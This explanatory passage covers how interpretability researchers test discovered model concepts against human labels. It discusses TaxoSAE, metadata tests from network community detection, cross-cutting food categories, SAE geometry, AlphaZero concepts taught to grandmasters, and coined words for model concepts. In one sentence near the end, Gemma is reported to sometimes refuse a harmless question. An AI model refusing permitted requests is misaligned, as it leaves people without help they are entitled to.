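None of the seven scores requires human labels, so this validation is internal, like the silhouette score. The scores do not penalize a feature for representing something people have no name for, and the protocol also works where no taxonomy exists.

But the similarity between images comes from the same encoder that supplied the SAE's input. If CLIP places unrelated things close together, they count as similar in the scores. One hierarchy put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under a general feature for "pool", probably because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for several of them. Another included angels among the birds, and comparison with a human taxonomy would expose both errors.

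Grandien and colleagues checked some of the scores against the human hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Parents were more abstract than their children in 94 per cent of pairs, and siblings had an average similarity of 0.86. The scores are therefore high for a good hierarchy, but this doesn't show that they are low for a bad one. If someone put owls and hammers under one parent, the parent's images would still be more varied than either child's, so it would still score as more abstract than both. Sibling similarity should be low in this case, but duplicate features also score highly on that measure.

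### Training features to follow a taxonomy

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoSAE*, instead trained SAEs to reproduce a taxonomy. They used two small taxonomies, each with three levels and 18 categories at the bottom. The first comes from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. It groups animals into six classes, such as mammal and insect, and groups those classes into vertebrates and invertebrates. The second sorts biographical facts, such as birth city and employer. Its lowest level comes from the database Freebase, and the researchers created the two levels above it.

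TaxoSAE has one SAE for each level. The first reads the language model's activation, and each of the others reads the reconstruction from the level below. Every category has its own feature. Training supplies only the lowest label, and the taxonomy determines the target for the next level:

target = the category whose members have the highest total probability
taxonomic loss = −ln(probability given to the target)

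Suppose the first SAE gives cow a probability of 0.5, antelope 0.2 and eagle 0.3. Mammal then totals 0.7 and becomes the target. The loss is 0.51 if the second SAE gives mammal a probability of 0.6, and 0.05 if it gives mammal 0.95. The full loss adds terms for reconstruction, sparsity, identifying the other part of the question (such as the person or the property), keeping the feature types separate, and predicting the answer.

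The researchers compared TaxoSAE with ordinary SAEs, choosing the feature for each category with the help of the labels. The table shows how often the strongest category feature was the right one, in per cent:

| Question about | Level read | Animals, TaxoSAE | Animals, ordinary | Biography, TaxoSAE | Biography, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained lowest category | middle | 86.9 | 53.1 | 100 | 82.1 |
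| Middle category | middle | 47.9 | 22.5 | 69.8 | 61.4 |
| Top category | top | 50.6 | 43.2 | 87.8 | 63.7 |
| Held-out lowest category | middle | 63.9 | 26.0 | 91.4 | 75.9 |
| Held-out lowest category | top | 76.1 | 56.8 | 94.8 | 59.3 |

(Guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time at the middle level. At the top level it would be right 50 per cent of the time for animals and 33 per cent for biography. Scores can fall below this because a narrow lead counted as wrong.)

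The first row is not independent evidence about how the language model organises concepts, because the loss rewarded TaxoSAE for matching the same labels used to validate it. Given enough capacity, TaxoSAE could probably learn a taxonomy that assigned the 18 animals to classes at random, and it would score just as well against that one. New wordings of the questions test whether the features recognise the trained categories reliably, but not whether the taxonomy extends beyond them.

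Held-out concepts provide a better test because, if the classes were random, nothing about a new animal such as a pig would reveal its class. Guo and colleagues tested TaxoSAE on 24 new animals, four from each class, and it identified the class far more often than chance. It classified twelve of the animals correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, but averaged about 28 per cent on the other twelve. It often misclassified sparrow and owl, among others.

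The biographical test is easier to pass because wording can reveal the answer. For example, "birth hospital" was new, but the training data included the similarly worded "birth city". Wording could also lead to errors. The SAE usually classed "advisor" as immediate family, and the researchers point out that questions about advisors have the same form as questions about relatives.

A second source of circularity is that the researchers trained the language model, GPT-2 Small, on the same taxonomies before training the SAEs. For animals, this included 1,126 questions about class membership, such as whether a cow is a mammal. The questions covered only the 18 trained animals, but they may have taught GPT-2 to separate animals by class more clearly. The held-out results therefore show that a taught division extends to new animals, not that GPT-2 had already organised animals by class.

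Two designs with similar agreement also behaved very differently. The researchers trained a single SAE with labels for all three biographical levels, and it identified 69.3 per cent of middle categories, compared with 69.8 per cent for TaxoSAE. When they replaced one lowest-level category with another inside each SAE, GPT-2 gave the answer for the new category 84.7 per cent of the time with TaxoSAE and 5.5 per cent with the single SAE.

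A stricter test of the taxonomy would use GPT-2 without the extra training and hold out a whole class. Reptiles are not in the animal taxonomy, so one could check whether questions about lizards and snakes still activate the vertebrate feature.

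## When several groupings of the same things are valid

Lizards are reptiles and reptiles are vertebrates, so the three categories nest. "Pet" and "reptile" are instead cross-cutting categories. Some lizards are pets, but so are hamsters, which are not reptiles, and crocodiles are reptiles but not pets. Since neither category contains the other, a single tree cannot represent both. A method that grouped animals by whether people keep them at home would score badly against a zoological taxonomy, even though its grouping is valid.

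### One law firm, several divisions

Network researchers have argued about this problem for years. Community detection groups nodes using only the links between them, but researchers usually judge the groups by whether they match some recorded fact about the nodes. *Community detection in networks* (2014) reported poor matches for every method tested. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (Peel, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) argues that a poor match is often weak evidence about how well the method works.

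One example is a law firm with 71 lawyers. A researcher recorded who was friends with whom, who worked on cases together and who gave whom advice. The data also include each lawyer's status (partner or associate), gender, office, type of practice and law school. A method that grouped the lawyers perfectly by office would look like a failure to anyone who had recorded only their type of practice.

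Peel and colleagues give four reasons why detected groups may not match the labels. All four can apply to a model's activations too:

| Reason | In the law firm | In a model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are irrelevant | friendships do not depend on law school | the model does not represent the labeled difference |
| The labels describe another aspect | the groups follow offices, the labels record practice | the clusters follow stories, as clustering C of the twelve words might, and the labels record kinds of thing |
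| There are no groups to find | the links are random or too sparse | the points form one continuous cloud, which k-means divides anyway |
| The method did badly | the search stopped at a poor solution | k-means split a large group and merged small ones |

A low score fits all four explanations, though most researchers assume that the method did badly. Errors in the data can also cause a mismatch. For example, a widely used network of American college football teams came with conference labels from a different season. Some of BERT's unmatched clusters probably reflect another aspect of the words. Unlabeled protein features could have any of these explanations, or they could reflect gaps in the database.

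The choice of labels can decide which method appears better. A well-known network records the friendships of 34 members of a karate club that later split into two factions. One standard model of the network fits best when it separates leaders from followers. A variant that accounts for some people having more friends than others fits best when it separates the factions, so it looks better when faction is the label. If the original researcher had recorded only who the club's officers were, the simpler model might have looked better on the same data.

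### Testing the labels directly

To find out whether a label has anything to do with the links, Peel and colleagues skip the community detection and test the label itself. They divide the nodes by label and assume that the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. The estimate for groups r and s is the share of possible links that exist:

ω_rs = m_rs/(n_r × n_s)

m_rs is the number of links between groups r and s, and n_r and n_s are the group sizes. From these estimates they calculate the entropy of the network, which is the number of bits needed to record its links once the groups are known. They then shuffle the labels many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an entropy at least as low as the entropy under the real labels.

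Suppose eight lawyers work in two offices of four, and each is friends with everyone in the same office and nobody in the other. Knowing the offices determines every friendship, so the entropy is 0. There are 35 ways to split eight people into two groups of four, and each of the other 34 leaves about 27 bits of entropy. The p-value for office is therefore 1/35, or about 0.03. If each office has two corporate lawyers and two litigators, splitting the lawyers by practice does no better than a typical random split, and its p-value is 0.54.

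These are the p-values for the real firm:

| Links | Status | Gender | Office | Practice | Law school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | < 0.000001 | 0.034 | < 0.000001 | 0.033 | 0.134 |
| Shared cases | < 0.001 | 0.094 | < 0.000001 | < 0.000001 | 0.922 |
| Advice | < 0.000001 | 0.010 | < 0.000001 | < 0.000001 | 0.205 |

Status, office and practice each describe part of the structure, so none of them alone can be the right answer.

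As with the protein features, a significant relationship can be weak. In artificial networks, the test detected relevant labels even when the groups were too faint for any algorithm to recover from the links alone. The result also depends on the model of the network. When the model allows some lawyers to have more links than others, the p-value for gender rises from 0.010 to 0.205 in the advice network but falls from 0.034 to 0.001 in the friendship network.

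A similar test would work for a language model. One could group words by label, measure how far their activations lie from the centre of each group, and compare the result with that for shuffled labels, without running k-means. If a label passed this test but matched no cluster, it would still be relevant, and the mismatch would have to come from the clustering method or from a larger difference that the clusters reflected instead.

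Peel and colleagues propose a second test to separate these two cases. They start from the labels and apply a penalty for moving nodes to other groups, which they gradually lower until the network reaches its best-fitting division. If the fit improves steadily, they conclude that the labels and the detected groups describe related aspects of the network. If the fit stays flat and then jumps, they conclude that the two describe different aspects. For friendships in the law firm, the search that started from office paused at an intermediate division, while the search that started from law school did not. Peel and colleagues conclude that law school is closer to the network's overall organisation, which is hard to reconcile with its p-value of 0.134. The fit might also improve steadily when the labels don't correspond to any good division and nothing slows the search.

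### Why the links cannot settle the answer

Peel and colleagues also prove that a network's links do not determine its true groups. A process that treats all the nodes as one group and links each pair at random could produce any network, and so could a process that puts every node in its own group and specifies each link exactly. Every network is therefore compatible with at least two "true" groupings, and the links alone are not enough to tell which is correct.

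This proof relies on two trivial groupings, so it doesn't show that all groupings are equally good. The karate club is a better example of multiple valid groupings, because both of its divisions are informative. The proof does show that finding the true groups requires an assumption about how the network arose. SAEs have a similar identifiability problem.

A second theorem is that all methods have the same average AMI over every possible true grouping, apart from a negligible difference for those that return a trivial clustering. This follows from the correction for chance, which makes the AMI of any fixed answer average 0 over all the shuffles of a grouping. The set of all possible groupings consists of such shuffles, except for the two trivial groupings, which shuffling doesn't change. With twelve items there are 4,213,597 possible groupings, so always answering "one cluster" would average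 1/4,213,597.

The theorem covers clustering in general, but it gives equal weight to millions of arbitrary groupings. One method can still outperform another on the groupings that matter in practice. Peel and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend matching the method to the kind of problem.

### Foods by kind and by occasion

People also use cross-cutting categories. *Food for thought* (Ross and Murphy, 1999) reports seven studies in which people named categories of food, rated foods and sorted them into groups. People classify foods both by kind, such as fruit or meat, and by occasion, such as breakfast foods.

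Suppose a researcher has labeled twelve foods in both ways:

| | Grain | Dairy | Meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | oatmeal, toast | yogurt, milk | bacon, sausage |
| Dinner | rice, pasta | mozzarella, parmesan | steak, lamb |

A method that separates breakfast foods from dinner foods has an ARI of 1 against the labels for occasion and −0.14 against the labels for kind, although the concept is equally real in both comparisons. With a hundred times as many foods in the same proportions, the second score would be −0.001, which is indistinguishable from chance.

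Scoring the clustering against each scheme separately is more informative than combining the two schemes into six labels, such as "breakfast dairy". Against the combined labels, the same clustering has an ARI of only 0.21, because it is coarser than they are.

The number of clusters can also determine which scheme a method finds. Suppose a model places different kinds of food 1 unit apart and different occasions 0.9 units apart, in unrelated directions, and foods that share both a kind and an occasion sit at the same point. These are the average squared distances to the cluster centres, which k-means tries to minimise:

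| Number of clusters | Best clustering | Distance | Next best | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | breakfast, dinner | 0.33 | one kind against the other two | 0.37 |
| 3 | grain, dairy, meat | 0.20 | one kind whole, the other two mixed and split by occasion | 0.23 |

On the same activations, k-means would therefore find occasions with k = 2 and kinds with k = 3. Hierarchical clustering with Ward's criterion would find only the kinds, because it would first join foods of the same kind, whose points are closest, and could not later separate them by occasion. An SAE could in principle have features for both "breakfast" and "dairy".

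### Trying many label schemes

Scores can be near zero under one scheme and high under another, so it makes sense to try several. But one of them may match by luck, as in a search over many features. If twenty independent schemes are all irrelevant, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05.

The law firm's table contains 15 tests, and 11 of the p-values are below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides this threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0033. Eight results pass: status and office for all three kinds of link, and practice for shared cases and advice. All the results for gender fail. All 11 pass under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which allows a small share of false discoveries. Bonferroni is the better choice if a single false match would be a serious problem, and Benjamini–Hochberg is better for finding schemes worth studying further.

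Peel and colleagues also tested whether genes from the same parasite were grouped together in nine networks of malaria parasite genes. One p-value was 0.020 and the others were above 0.05. If the label were irrelevant, nine independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low 17 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a relationship.

The same caution applies to counting a BERT cluster as matched if it fits any of several schemes. The shuffled-tag baseline would have to cover all the schemes at once, with each word keeping its full set of labels.

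### Concepts that an SAE's design can miss

The design of the discovery method can also cause a mismatch by ruling out some groupings. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE design assumes concepts have a certain geometry and has difficulty finding concepts with a different one.

In a ReLU SAE, the basic kind, a feature fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so it fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose small, medium and large objects are equally common and lie in that order along a line. No single boundary separates medium objects from both of the others. The highest F1 a feature can reach for medium objects is 0.67, by firing on medium and large objects together, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

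JumpReLU SAEs have the same limitation. A TopK SAE allows a fixed number of features to fire on each input. Features compete for those places, which makes their boundaries more flexible, but the SAE assumes that concepts differ in direction and need similar numbers of features. Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an alternative in which features fire according to how close the activation is to a learned reference point, and the number of active features can vary.

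The first test of the designs used artificial points in two dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1 for a concept that a straight line could separate, but stayed below 0.5 for one that a straight line could not. SpaDE reached 1 for both. In another test, five concepts varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE explained 80 per cent of a concept's variance only if it had more active features than the concept had dimensions.

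These tests favour SpaDE, because the researchers built it to handle the two properties of the artificial data, so evidence from trained networks matters more. On DINOv2's activations for photographs from ten classes, SpaDE had the features that best matched single classes, some with an F1 of 1. But each SAE had only 200 features, and the photograph classes were mutually exclusive. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study overlapping concepts. "Breakfast" might be difficult for SpaDE, because breakfast grains, dairy and meats could lie in three separate places, each with its own reference point.

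A low score for one SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept, so a different design is worth trying. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from those that treat them as points. A grouping found by both kinds of method is less likely to result from the assumptions of either.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

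In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested concepts without matching them to existing categories. They studied AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. They treated a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can be taught and then use on a new problem.

To find complex positions, they took those on which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength chose different moves. AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. For each position, the researchers looked for a direction v in the activations that separates them:

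minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is an activation from the preferred line and z⁻ is one from an inferior line at the same depth. A vector of zeros would satisfy this condition as printed, so the actual calculation presumably requires a margin. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero. For some concepts, such as avoiding a threat, the inequality is reversed.

Schut and colleagues then filtered the candidates in two ways.

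To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, then measured how often it chose the same moves as the full version on new positions. A concept passed only if this training improved agreement more than training on random positions did. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

They tested each remaining direction for novelty by trying to rebuild it from the main directions of AlphaZero's activations, first on 17,184 positions from its own games and then on the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1 per cent, leaving less than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

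The novelty filter compares games rather than people's knowledge. Grandmasters might understand an idea perfectly well but rarely have the chance to use it.

Four leading grandmasters took part in the final test. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

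| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the four grandmasters improved from 25 to 46 per cent, but the fourth improved by only one puzzle. If studying the lines had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. No control group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The players may have learned its general style rather than particular concepts, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier.

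The grandmasters' comments provide some further evidence. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the opponent's position, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster had originally wanted to put it. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". This player found AlphaZero's moves in none of the first four puzzles for that concept and in two of the four new ones. With a different concept, a player found the right move before studying AlphaZero's lines but failed to find the right move in a later puzzle, so the test can also produce evidence against a concept.

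### Whether human vocabulary is too narrow

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) cite the chess study, which Kim also co-wrote, as evidence that machines have useful concepts for which people have no words. They argue that even familiar labels can mislead. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a language model whose activity followed the sentiment of a text, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the unit represents what they mean by sentiment, and to overlook the differences. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name until someone has studied those differences.

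They also propose teaching new words to models. In one experiment, they added a word to the language model Gemma's vocabulary and trained only that word's vector. The training examples paired answers that Gemma had scored highly with ones it had scored poorly, so the word should stand for what Gemma rates as a good answer. Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for extremely "good" ones in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for the opposite, though in the second case it sometimes refused to answer a harmless question. The difference is modest, but the word also worked in a negative phrase that had not been part of its training.

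There is a good case for keeping human labels as the main test, because a model's groups can fail to match them, whereas a word invented for a feature will always match that feature. Existing words can also be combined to describe unfamiliar things, as Hewitt and colleagues did when they explained that their new word produced effusive answers with rich language. They accept that long descriptions may be possible, but reply that a short word is easier to use and combine with others.

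Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once models exceed human abilities, as AlphaZero did in chess, though some people expect it to close as models improve. If Hewitt and colleagues are right, human labels will cover a shrinking share of what models represent. A poor match with those labels would then be less informative, but a good match would be as informative as before.

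The two sides disagree more about vocabulary than about testing. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that new words do not settle whether an explanation is faithful to the model. They would judge a word by whether people can use it to communicate with the model or control it. This is also an external test, although it doesn't require an existing category. It is easier to run in chess, where strong players can try an idea and a computer can evaluate the result, than on a language model feature with no obvious task.
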